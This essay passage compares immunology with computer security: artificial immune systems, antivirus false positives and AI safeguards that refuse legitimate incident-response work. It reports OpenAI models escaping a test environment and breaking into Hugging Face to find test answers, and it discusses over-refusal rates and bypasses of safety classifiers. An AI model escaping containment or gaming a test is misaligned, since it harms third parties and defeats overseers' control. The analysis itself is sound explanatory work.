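The algorithm likewise receives two kinds of information. One is a stream of possible culprits, such as the names of the programs that are making system calls. The other is a set of measurements that indicate whether the computer is in trouble. A sudden surge in outgoing traffic might count as a danger signal, for example, and a steady rate as a safe signal. The algorithm then combines them:

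1. Each artificial cell collects the names of active programs and adds up the signals it receives during the same period.
2. When the total reaches the cell's limit, it stops collecting. It labels its whole collection dangerous if the danger signals outweighed the safe ones, and safe if they did not.
3. The algorithm calculates, for each program, the share of its appearances that carried the dangerous label. It raises an alarm if this share exceeds a threshold.

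If a program appears in 40 collections and 30 of them are dangerous, its score is 0.75. The cells have different limits and therefore sample periods of different lengths, so a program that was merely active at a bad moment should also appear in many safe collections.

The algorithm's advantage over negative selection is that a new but harmless program can run without causing an alarm, provided that nothing goes wrong at the same time. It also does not need a complete record of the self. But someone has to decide which measurements indicate danger, and harmless activity can produce the same readings, as when an employee uploads a large video. A legitimate program that runs only briefly, during an attack, will appear only in dangerous collections. The algorithm could therefore attack a repair tool that an administrator started in response to the attack.

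In 2005 Garrett surveyed the main types of artificial immune system, including those based on danger theory, and asked whether each was distinctive and effective. All of them largely met these standards, but only two met both with any certainty. The early results do not suggest that borrowing a mechanism from immunology guarantees better performance than ordinary statistics.

### A self that changes after training

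Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997) pointed out in *Principles of a Computer Immune System* that vendors, administrators and users change computers all the time, so a defence's record of normal behaviour begins to go out of date as soon as training ends. In the seven-day test of LISYS, 137 new kinds of legitimate connection appeared, about 20 a day, even though Hofmeyr and Forrest had already removed the most changeable traffic.

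LISYS adapted by constantly replacing its detectors. In the later simulations, a detector lasted about two weeks on average, and each replacement trained for four days on current traffic. New user habits therefore became part of the self within a few weeks, without manual updates. About 23 per cent of the detectors were in training at any time and contributed nothing to the defence.

The same mechanism can make a defence tolerate an attack. If an intruder is active throughout the four days, LISYS deletes the new detectors that match the intruder's connections. Somayaji and colleagues warned in a 1997 paper that malicious users might "train" an adaptive defence in this way. Hofmeyr and Forrest assumed that hostile connections were rare, so few detectors would be lost, but that assumption fails for a persistent intruder.

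Somayaji and Forrest, who designed pH, faced the same choice more openly. Once a program's anomalies reached a set limit, pH accepted its recent behaviour as normal. A limit of five kept interruptions to a minimum but made it easy for pH to learn to accept an attack. The two advised a limit below ten when pH was new to a computer, and at least 20 once pH had settled down. To guard against sudden attacks, they had pH discard what it had recently learned about a program if more than 12 of that program's last 128 calls were anomalous. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the anomalies out.

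The speed of learning thus works much like a detection threshold. A defence that learns slowly keeps attacking legitimate programs after they change, while one that learns quickly soon accepts an intruder. An administrator who knows about a planned update could ease this trade-off by resetting pH's record of the program afterwards, so that pH would learn it afresh instead of treating each new pattern as a sign of attack. The program would be unprotected while pH relearned it, and an intruder with the administrator's privileges could issue the same command.

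Updates matter more for a defence that monitors AI agents, because when a developer replaces the model behind an agent, every copy may start to behave differently on the same day. A defence trained on the old model could then flag every copy at once, even if its average false-positive rate had been low.

### Voting and accumulated evidence

Interest in these experiments faded, but a group of biologists and computer scientists that included Forrest tried to revive it in *Challenges in cybersecurity* (Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, 2023). They noted that the best-known successes, including LISYS and pH, were decades old, but thought newer technology made the comparison with immunity more useful. For example, companies now run much of their software in containers, which are self-sufficient packages that a computer can copy or destroy as easily as the body replaces a cell.

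The review by Schrom and colleagues offers a framework and a list of open questions, but no new experiments. Security engineers often add layers of defence so that a later layer can stop what an earlier one missed. Schrom and colleagues warn that if every layer can block a program by itself, each new layer also adds another chance of an autoimmune error, in which the defence blocks a legitimate program. They suggested letting several detectors vote instead, an idea they took from T cells, which compete with regulatory cells for a growth signal before a full immune response can begin.

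Suppose that three detectors each catch 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flag 5 per cent of legitimate programs, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for blocking a program | Attacks caught | Legitimate programs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | 5% |
| Any of the three | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| At least two of the three | 97.2% | 0.7% |

Voting among three detectors reduces both false alarms and missed attacks compared with a single detector, whereas moving one detector's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The gain comes from combining three separate judgements, and it disappears if the detectors make the same mistakes. Three detectors trained on the same record of normal behaviour would all flag a newly updated program as unfamiliar. Voting is more useful if the detectors rely on different evidence, such as unfamiliar behaviour, a known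 sign of attack and actual damage.

Schrom and colleagues also recommended that defences keep learning both what is legitimate and what is hostile, just as T cells undergo further checks after they leave the thymus. They did not resolve who would supply reliable examples, and an intruder could interfere with that supply. They also pointed out that the best balance between missed threats and false attacks can shift. Medicine has become better at treating infections than at treating autoimmunity, so missing an infection may now be less dangerous, relative to a false attack, than it was for most of human evolution. Similarly, a company that can restore its systems quickly from backups can use a less aggressive defence.

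Slips, a free intrusion prevention system from the Stratosphere Laboratory at the Czech Technical University in Prague, is a current example of working software that uses ideas from immunology. It combines machine learning with known signs of attack rather than generating random detectors, and its developers have been adding immune ideas to it. Slips collects evidence about each network address over a period of time and gives each piece of evidence a threat level and a degree of confidence. It raises an alert only when the combined evidence passes a threshold, much as a detector in LISYS had to match ten times. Copies of Slips on different computers can share what they find. Each copy weighs a report by how much it trusts the sender, which makes it harder for one faulty or hostile copy to make the others treat a legitimate computer as a threat.

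Blocking is optional in Slips, so an operator can run it for weeks as a detector only, count how many legitimate addresses it would have cut off, and adjust the threshold before turning on blocking. Somayaji and Forrest learned about the frozen displays only because they ran pH on machines they used every day. A trial without blocking would reveal many such mistakes without disrupting users, although it could not show how much harm each one would have done.

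## The record of security software that damaged what it protected

The artificial immune systems of the 1990s ran on a few dozen computers at most, while commercial security software runs on many millions, often with permission to quarantine or delete files by itself. An error in such software once led hospitals to turn patients away.

### McAfee and the Windows system file

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent customers a routine update to the patterns its software used to recognise malicious programs. It had designed one new pattern to catch W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system files. According to US-CERT's official alert, *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), the pattern also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate part of Windows, on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. McAfee's software quarantined the file, and the computers crashed, restarted repeatedly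 or lost their network connections.

The McAfee error was autoimmunity in the strict sense, and it resembled molecular mimicry. *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), a post on the blog 404 Tech Support, describes a briefing at which a McAfee engineer explained the error to angry customers. The pattern used to detect the virus was not specific enough, so it also matched a healthy file. Testing missed this because an engineer had changed the test environment to match a government customer's, and nobody had changed it back. As a result, the tests left out the combination of Windows and McAfee software that failed.

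McAfee first estimated that the error had affected less than 0.5 per cent of its business accounts. It changed this to "a small percentage" after customers objected, according to CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap*. The company never said how many computers were affected. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses as high as 300,000.

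Although the average was low, the McAfee update affected a large share of computers at some organisations. The Independent cited local reports that it affected 8,000 of the 25,000 computers in the University of Michigan's health system and medical school, and 2,500 of 6,000 at a hospital in Syracuse, New York. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* repeated an Associated Press report that a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

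McAfee soon issued a corrected update, but the computers that most needed it could not download it. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* pointed out that the central program many companies used to distribute McAfee's updates had helped spread the bad one but could not repair machines without a network connection. McAfee advised customers to carry a repair tool to each computer on portable media. For many people that meant a USB stick, but BetaNews' *One very false positive* noted that Windows also needed svchost.exe to read USB sticks.

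Technicians therefore had to visit the machines one at a time. The head of a computer forensics firm expected each repair to take about 30 minutes. If the guess of 300,000 affected computers was right, the repairs would take 150,000 hours in total. Jason estimated the disruption at a few hours to a few days per organisation.

### Sophos and its own updater

On 19 September 2012 another antivirus company, Sophos, released a faulty rule that identified many programs with an updating function as malware, including Sophos's own updater. The Register's *Sophos antivirus classifies its own update kit as malware* (2012) called the error "auto-immune". Sophos issued a corrected rule the same day, but on many computers its software had already quarantined the program that would have installed the fix. One reader explained that administrators could send out new settings centrally but still had to clear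 the quarantine on every affected machine.

The damage was worse where customers had set the software to delete suspicious files. In a comment on *Sophos detecting itself as SHH/Updater-B* (Liston, 2012), a notice on a security website, someone from a medical facility wrote that Sophos's software had deleted the updaters for Adobe Flash, Java and other programs from hundreds of computers. It had also deleted a file that the facility's patient-records program needed in order to start. This is one anonymous comment, but others reported similar deletions.

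Losing the updaters left the computers more exposed to real attacks, because Flash and Java were frequent targets and could no longer receive security fixes automatically. In the same way, people whose antibodies destroy their own neutrophils are more vulnerable to infection.

Sophos said that calls to its main support centres rose to ten times the normal level, but it did not publish a count of affected computers. In its report on the incident, summarised in iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error*, Sophos blamed an analyst who had coded the rule incorrectly. The rule then passed a 12-step testing procedure because a reviewer missed the error, someone misread the test results, and the test environments did not match one another.

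### Welchia, a worm released to remove a worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster infected more than 100,000 Windows computers in its first week. A week after Blaster appeared, someone released a second worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's fix for the flaw and restarted the machine.

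Each of these steps might have helped a single computer. But inside a large organisation, thousands of machines tried to download the repair at once, and the traffic overwhelmed the network, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*. The US Navy and Marine Corps then shared an intranet with about 97,000 users. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that Welchia slowed web services on 50,000 of the intranet's PCs almost to a standstill, and that the Navy and its contractors took about two days to contain the worm.

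Welchia's harm was immunopathology. Blaster was a real threat and the flaw it exploited was a real weakness, but Welchia's response was far too broad. The Navy gained little because its antivirus software was already stopping Blaster. Welchia did not eliminate Blaster elsewhere either, as Blaster was still infecting new computers a year later.

The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver thought the Welchia episode should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), a message to a security mailing list, he cited a report that three-quarters of the Navy's intranet had become unusable. Five years later, Stacey and Bar-Yam nevertheless proposed self-propagating security software, on condition that it was non-destructive. Welchia was built to destroy only Blaster, but the people running the affected networks could not control how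 fast it spread, which shows how hard that condition is to meet. Proposals to send AI against rogue AI raise the same problem.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CrowdStrike's Falcon software includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

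CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. It released new versions of the software in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files of detection patterns to help Falcon keep up with new kinds of attack, but these files did not go through the same stages.

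CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of pattern that could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, when Falcon supplied only 20. In the company's tests and in the first four patterns of this type, the 21st entry was a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon did not try to read the missing item. One of the patterns sent out in July specified a value for the 21st entry. Falcon then tried to read a 21st item, ran past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows. The program that checked new patterns had approved this one because it was also written as if there were 21 items.

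CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Administrators had to fix each of these by hand unless they could automate the job, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. More than 97 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by the evening of 24 July, and about 99 per cent by 29 July, close to the usual level. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* cites an estimate by the insurance services company Parametrix that the outage would cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

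The outage was caused by a malfunction, not by Falcon mistaking a legitimate program for a threat. The July update was only supposed to collect information about possible new attacks. The outage shows how much damage a single fault can do when a defence has deep access to millions of computers, but it is not evidence of how often detectors make mistakes.

### Why the damage was so large

Security software often makes small mistakes. Lucas Lundgren, a security expert quoted in Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*, said he would not be angry if McAfee mistook his DVD player software for a virus. The mistake with svchost.exe was serious because Windows depended on that file and McAfee's software had the power to remove it. Vendors have good reasons for wanting such power. For instance, Falcon's driver loads early as a computer starts so that it can catch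 malicious programs that do the same. But a fault at that stage can prevent the computer from starting.

NVIDIA's Sentry would have a comparable weakness because it guards the only path between an agent and its AI model. A fault in Sentry could cut off every agent on the machine, including those behaving properly.

A single error could cause thousands of failures because so many computers ran the same software. McAfee's bad pattern damaged computers running one version of Windows, and large organisations tended to run the same version on most of their PCs. The CrowdStrike file crashed only Windows computers with recent versions of Falcon, not Macs or Linux machines. Microsoft estimated that less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines were affected, but the disruption was much greater than that share suggests because many of the affected machines belonged to companies that run critical services.

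The updates spread so quickly that there was little time to notice a problem. The Register (2010) reported that American companies that installed McAfee's updates automatically were among the worst affected. Jason thought many organisations on the US west coast escaped because the update came out early in their morning. Some customers escaped because they had turned off McAfee's scanning of running programs, a choice that would normally have left them less protected.

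Recovery took so long mainly because the failures disabled the means of repair. McAfee's customers lost their network connections, Sophos's lost their updater and CrowdStrike's lost the use of the whole computer. Each vendor had a correction ready within hours, or had stopped the faulty update, while administrators were still going from machine to machine. A defence that quarantines AI agents would create the same difficulty if a company used some of those agents to run the defence or restore its systems.

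### Staged releases and their price

After the outage, CrowdStrike began to release detection patterns in stages as well. It now sends a new pattern to a small group of computers first, then to successively larger groups if nothing goes wrong during a waiting period, and it can withdraw the pattern at any stage. Customers also have more control over when they receive new patterns. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to a random 1 per cent of the affected computers and withdrawn it just as quickly, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release resembles the longer interval between volunteers that European regulators recommended after the TGN1412 trial.

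Delaying a patch to test it also carries a risk. In 2003 the Navy was vulnerable to the Welchia worm because it was still testing Microsoft's patch for the flaw the worm exploited, having had trouble with earlier patches. A Navy official said it would have been better to install the patch two days sooner.

For a computer outside the first group, a delay is worthwhile if:

*q* × C_bad > *r* × C_attack

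Here *q* is the probability that the update is faulty and would disable the computer, and *r* is the probability that an attack gets in because of the delay. C_bad and C_attack are the losses from the two events. The formula assumes that the first group reveals the fault in time. Jason wrote that McAfee released updates almost daily and had made one such mistake in about four years, which puts *q* at roughly one in 1,400 for a vulnerable computer. If the two losses are equal, a delay of a few hours is worthwhile as long as it lets in fewer than one attack per 1,400 updates. Jason suggested a feature that would show an organisation how many of its detections came from the latest update, which would have helped it estimate *r*. During a fast outbreak such as Welchia's, *r* could rise enough to make updating immediately the better choice.

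He also saw a flaw in McAfee's advice that customers could delay updates and let others find the problems, asking, "What happens if everybody delays?" CrowdStrike's method avoids this problem because the vendor decides which customers get an update first.

Sending an update to a small first group of computers is much more likely to reveal a crash that affects every computer than a mistake that affects only a few. Suppose a company protects 10 million computers and 100 of them run an unusual laboratory program. A random first group of 1 per cent has about a 37 per cent chance of including none of the 100. If an update wrongly quarantines that program, the company may see no problem and send the update to everyone. Releasing updates to AI defences in stages would therefore do more to prevent a mass shutdown of common agents than to protect a customer whose agent is unlike any other.

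McAfee also planned a list of critical system files that its software should not attack, and a laboratory to test updates on copies of customers' standard systems. The laboratory's role would be roughly like that of the AIRE gene in the thymus, because it would expose detectors to parts of the self that they would otherwise encounter only after release. Softpedia's *Sophos Blames Update Incident on Error Made by Analyst, Other Factors* reports that Sophos planned to make its updater more resilient and to replace the "Delete" option with a quarantine from which customers could recover files.

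There is little evidence that such changes work. CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, and the disaster came through the files it did not stage, but that is a single event. Even several years without such a failure would prove little, because failures on this scale were already rare. IEEE Spectrum's writer also recalled that McAfee made similar promises after an earlier false positive in 2008.

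### Automated responses in 2025 and 2026

Newer tools act on user accounts and credentials as well as files. On the morning of 19 April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, had locked users out because their passwords had supposedly leaked. One of those users described his lockout in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). A new Microsoft program for handling leaked passwords had appeared in his organisation's system that morning, and he suspected that Microsoft had just switched it on. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reported that many administrators thought the alerts were false because the affected accounts had unique passwords.

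Microsoft agreed that it had generated the alerts by mistake, but gave a different cause. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that the company blamed an error in how it logged tokens, the digital passes that keep users signed in. Under either explanation, an automated defence treated legitimate users as compromised and locked them out of their accounts.

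A year later, Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, damaged part of the system computers use to decide which software and websites to trust. DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, had revoked 60 certificates after a security incident, some of them linked to a malware campaign. Microsoft responded on 30 April 2026 with a new detection rule. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) explains that the rule was too broad and also matched DigiCert's legitimate root certificates, on which many others depend. Defender removed these root certificates from some computers. As in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a response to a real threat set off the autoimmunity.

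Recovery was much easier than in 2010 or 2012. DigiCert's security chief wrote in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026) that a corrected update should restore the certificates automatically. This was possible because Defender had not disabled its own updater. However, some organisations had already mistaken the alerts for genuine infections and rebuilt entire systems.

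The defences in these two cases cut off accounts and removed certificates but did not disconnect healthy computers, which Microsoft's automatic attack disruption can do. It combines signals from email, devices and accounts, then disables accounts or isolates computers that it flags as used by an attacker. Microsoft says that it first runs new detectors in a mode that takes no action, then releases them gradually. Isolation ends after a set time, and a customer's security staff can reverse it sooner. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* says that the preview version fully isolates only employees' workstations, not servers. It warns that reversing a mistake may still take too long if the affected user cannot reach anyone for 90 minutes.

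These restraints matter even more because an attacker might be able to provoke an automated defence into shutting down the organisation it protects. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) examines this danger.

### Failures without a denominator

Microsoft says that, based on real use, at least 99 per cent of its containment actions are correct. The company's own experts and models determine which actions were correct. The figure measures precision, so up to one action in 100 may hit a healthy account or computer. It does not measure how many attacks the system misses, and a vendor can raise precision by acting only on the clearest cases.

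Even so, it is more useful for estimating error rates than the stories of McAfee and Sophos, which give the number of victims but not the number of files that the software checked or quarantined correctly. Those stories are also a biased sample, because the press seldom reports small errors such as a false alarm about a DVD player. It also misses most of the attacks that the software prevents, apart from those that vendors choose to publicise. Microsoft, for example, describes how automatic isolation stopped an attack on the sales company QNET in 128 seconds. Vendors could replace such selected cases with a rate by publishing how many isolations they carried out each year and how many their customers reversed as mistaken.

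## AI safeguards and bot filters that blocked legitimate users and agents

A faulty AI safeguard refuses a harmless request, passes it to a weaker model or leads the provider to close the user's account. Unlike a faulty antivirus update, it can't crash a hospital's computers. Users can often rephrase the request or take it to another company. These workarounds help less when the user is responding to an attack and the evidence looks dangerous, as the AI company Hugging Face found in July 2026.

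### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. To see their full ability, it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that normally block such work. The models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they broke in on 11 July and Hugging Face shut them out two days later.

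Hugging Face already used language models to sort its security alerts, and several signals taken together revealed a break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). To reconstruct what the intruder had done, the company then sent attack commands and malicious code from its logs to commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, as the company put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

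Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. The model helped the company analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that it said would usually take days. Using its own computers also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

The first disclosure did not name the models that refused, but Hugging Face named them in a longer report on 27 July as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to a summary by the consultancy noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Bomey and Sabin had named Mythos. The difference is smaller than it looks because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra filters, as Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* explains.

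Immune systems can make a similar mistake. Experiments in mice have shown that killer T cells sometimes destroy antigen-presenting cells, which display the same viral fragments as infected cells. An investigator's request likewise contains pieces of the attack. A filter that looks only at the content of a request can't tell an investigator from an attacker, however well it is trained, because the difference lies in who is asking and why.

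### Whether the refusals delayed containment

Press accounts differ on how the refusals affected Hugging Face's response to the attack. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company used GLM 5.2 to detect and understand the attack, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) gave a similar account. According to the full headline of TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*, GLM "contained" the intruder. Soni and Singh described a more modest role in the body of *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, writing that Hugging Face used the model to analyse data from the hack.

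The companies' own accounts suggest that the earlier refusals did not prolong the intrusion, because GLM neither detected nor expelled the intruder. Hugging Face wrote that it met the refusals when it started the log analysis. Some of those logs were the agent's own records, which the company retrieved from an outside machine "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion", according to its July report, quoted at length in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face therefore can't have tried to analyse those records before it had begun to push the intruder out.

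OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun forensic work with open models by the time the two companies made contact. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who helped write a post-mortem that the response team reviewed, also said that detection and containment came before the investigation.

The refusals obstructed the investigation, but there is no good evidence that they kept the intruder inside for longer. They could still have slowed the clean-up, because a company can't be confident that it has revoked all the stolen passwords until it knows which ones were taken. Hugging Face wanted to analyse the logs partly to find this out.

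None of these accounts gives the time lost. According to SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, Hugging Face used AI to rebuild its timelines in about a day, work that once took three or four, so losing all AI help would have added roughly two or three days. Hugging Face presumably lost less because it found a substitute, but a small company without the hardware to run a large open-weight model might have lost the full two or three days.

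Slow detection probably did more to keep the intruder inside. Noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced signals, but the company's systems failed to raise the priority of those alerts. The break-in also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day. On this evidence, its monitor had been too insensitive, the opposite of the fault in Anthropic's safeguards.

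Lee writes that the intruder had scattered code from its test around the systems, and that the responders could not tell this code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The responders rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Some of what they discarded must have been harmless, but they could replace it from those copies.

### Arguments over the refusals

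David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, concluded from the case that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security." In the same post, which Forlini quotes, he saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also cited the Chinese model Kimi K3, which he said had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to fix.

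Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage as long as attackers can get capable models elsewhere. Attackers can get models without safeguards. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers advertise as "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), which reports the count, notes that ThreatDown has a commercial interest in the subject.

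Sacks is right that the safeguards impaired defence, if defence includes finding out what an intruder did, but that doesn't mean there is no reason for them. His argument works only if freely downloadable models are about as useful to attackers as the safeguarded ones. Forlini cites a report that GLM 5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But Fable 5 was considerably stronger, and scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8 on one difficult programming benchmark. While such a gap lasts, safeguards on the strongest models deny attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere. The real disagreement is over how much that benefit is worth compared with the harm to defenders, and the Hugging Face case provides evidence only about the harm.

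Companies also can't just take a user's word. Soni and Singh report that attackers in some recent breaches persuaded models that their work was legitimate defence. A filter that let through anyone who claimed to be investigating a break-in would also let through attackers who made the same claim.

Another response to Sacks is that Hugging Face could have prepared better. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes that gave vetted users their most capable models for security work. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the break-in. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst, told Soni and Singh that AI companies should keep their safeguards but change who gets access to which abilities.

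Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, told SecureWorld that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way round the safeguards. Her claim is compatible with the point about existing programmes, because a programme that reviews applications in advance is of little use to a company that discovers during a break-in that it needs one. Lee said, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which published the post-mortem, advised companies to check beforehand that their chosen model and an open-weight substitute can analyse malicious code.

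Hugging Face largely accepted this criticism. Its main advice to other defenders was to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, telling Forlini that closed models were dangerous to rely on during an attack because they might flag the user's account or refuse to examine evidence. The problem he described is real, though his company's business depends on open models.

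### How often safeguards refuse harmless requests

One refused investigation doesn't show how often safeguards make mistakes, and measured error rates vary widely with the tester's choice of requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 model refused 38 per cent of them outright. Few people ask questions this awkward, so the figure is a poor guide to daily use, but it shows that a model can learn to react to a dangerous-sounding word even when the request is harmless.

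Filters do far better on ordinary traffic. The best-documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company described in early 2025. These are separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. Anthropic writes down which kinds of content are acceptable and which are not, has a model generate many examples of each, and trains the classifiers on them. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round the safeguards, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

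On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An earlier Anthropic prototype was also hard to defeat, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

A successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in January 2026 and refused only 0.05 per cent of production traffic. Its first stage, a test that needs little computation, checks the main model's internal activity on every exchange. It passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier that examines the question and answer together. The first stage can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. If it wrongly passed on 5 per cent of harmless exchanges, for instance, and the second stage wrongly refused 1 per cent of those, the system would wrongly refuse 0.05 per cent of harmless exchanges. T cells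 also avoid some false alarms by needing co-stimulation as well as a matching antigen. With two stages, though, an attack gets through if either one misses it.

These percentages are averages over everyone who uses the model, and most people never ask about pathogens or malicious code. If one request in 500 came from people who work on such subjects, and all the mistaken refusals fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05 per cent would mean that the filter refused a quarter of their requests. For a company like Hugging Face in the middle of an investigation, the rate may be close to 100 per cent, because almost everything it needs to send is part of an attack.

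The filters in the two tests were also aimed mainly at chemical, biological and similar weapons, so the results don't carry over to filters for hacking. CEPA, a think tank that argues for giving defenders wider access, quotes the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger as saying that attacking and defending a network begin with the same steps. Legitimate and hostile requests therefore overlap more in this field than in most.

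Anthropic chose to accept many false positives from its safeguards against hacking. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed those safeguards in Fable. When Anthropic re-released the models on 30 June, it had strengthened the safeguards and set the classifiers to trigger even on some requests it knew were probably harmless. "[A] request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier," the company wrote in a statement quoted by The Stack. The intruder entered Hugging Face's systems less than two weeks after the re-release.

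After its safeguards missed something they should have caught, Anthropic lowered their threshold, which also blocked legitimate users. Its statement, as The Stack quotes it, doesn't give the number of users affected.

Anthropic reduced the effect on some users by having Fable 5 pass cybersecurity requests to an older model, Soni and Singh report. An answer from a weaker model does less harm than no answer, but a user who paid for the stronger model may get worse security advice, which matters if they are looking for a flaw that an attacker might find first. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 for security work because the safeguards on newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

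### Closed accounts and appeals

A refusal affects one request, while a closed account cuts the user off from every task, including tasks unrelated to what caused the suspicion. It also stops any agent that works through the account.

Anthropic reports that it banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. It therefore reversed about 3 per cent of the bans that users appealed, and about one in 850 of all bans.

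Anthropic reversed one ban in 850 on appeal, which sets only a minimum on the number of bans that it recognises as mistakes. Many of the banned accounts probably belonged to spammers or to people who had opened dozens of them, and such users have little reason to appeal. But some legitimate users will also have given up, opened an account with a competitor or never learned that they could appeal. Anthropic also judges the appeals against its own bans, and a cybersecurity researcher may find it hard to prove that an old conversation was innocent.

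It is also not a false-positive rate, which would require the number of legitimate accounts that Anthropic did not ban. A better estimate would come from reviewing a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, with reviewers who don't know the automated system's decision. Speed also matters, because a ban that the company reverses after two weeks counts as a success for the appeals process but doesn't help someone who needed the account during a weekend break-in.

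### How verified access works, and whom it leaves out

In verified-access programmes, the provider checks who users are and what work they do, which the content of a request may not show. It then applies looser safeguards to verified accounts. If the check works, attackers are much rarer among verified users than among the public, so a suspicious request from a verified user is weaker evidence of an attack. This can reduce false refusals for defenders without loosening the safeguards for everyone.

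OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals prove their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team. Verified users meet fewer refusals in defensive work, although the rules still forbid them to steal data or attack systems without permission. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also asks users to apply. The company's Project Glasswing is more selective. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, many of them responsible for widely used software, access to a Mythos model it had not released to the public.

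The Context (2026) objects that such programmes let AI companies decide who can use the best security tools. Honest defenders have to apply and wait, or accept a weaker model, while attackers do neither. A large bank can assign someone to the paperwork, but getting access is harder for a volunteer who maintains open-source software, or for a researcher in a country where the provider doesn't offer the programme. Some people who investigate governments or criminal groups also have good reason not to reveal their identity.

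The programmes also leave out anyone who did not expect to need them. Hospitals and schools suffer break-ins, but few would think to register with an AI company as a cybersecurity defender. Their most realistic option is probably to hire a security firm that already has access, but firms may be unavailable during a wave of attacks, when many victims would want the same ones at once.

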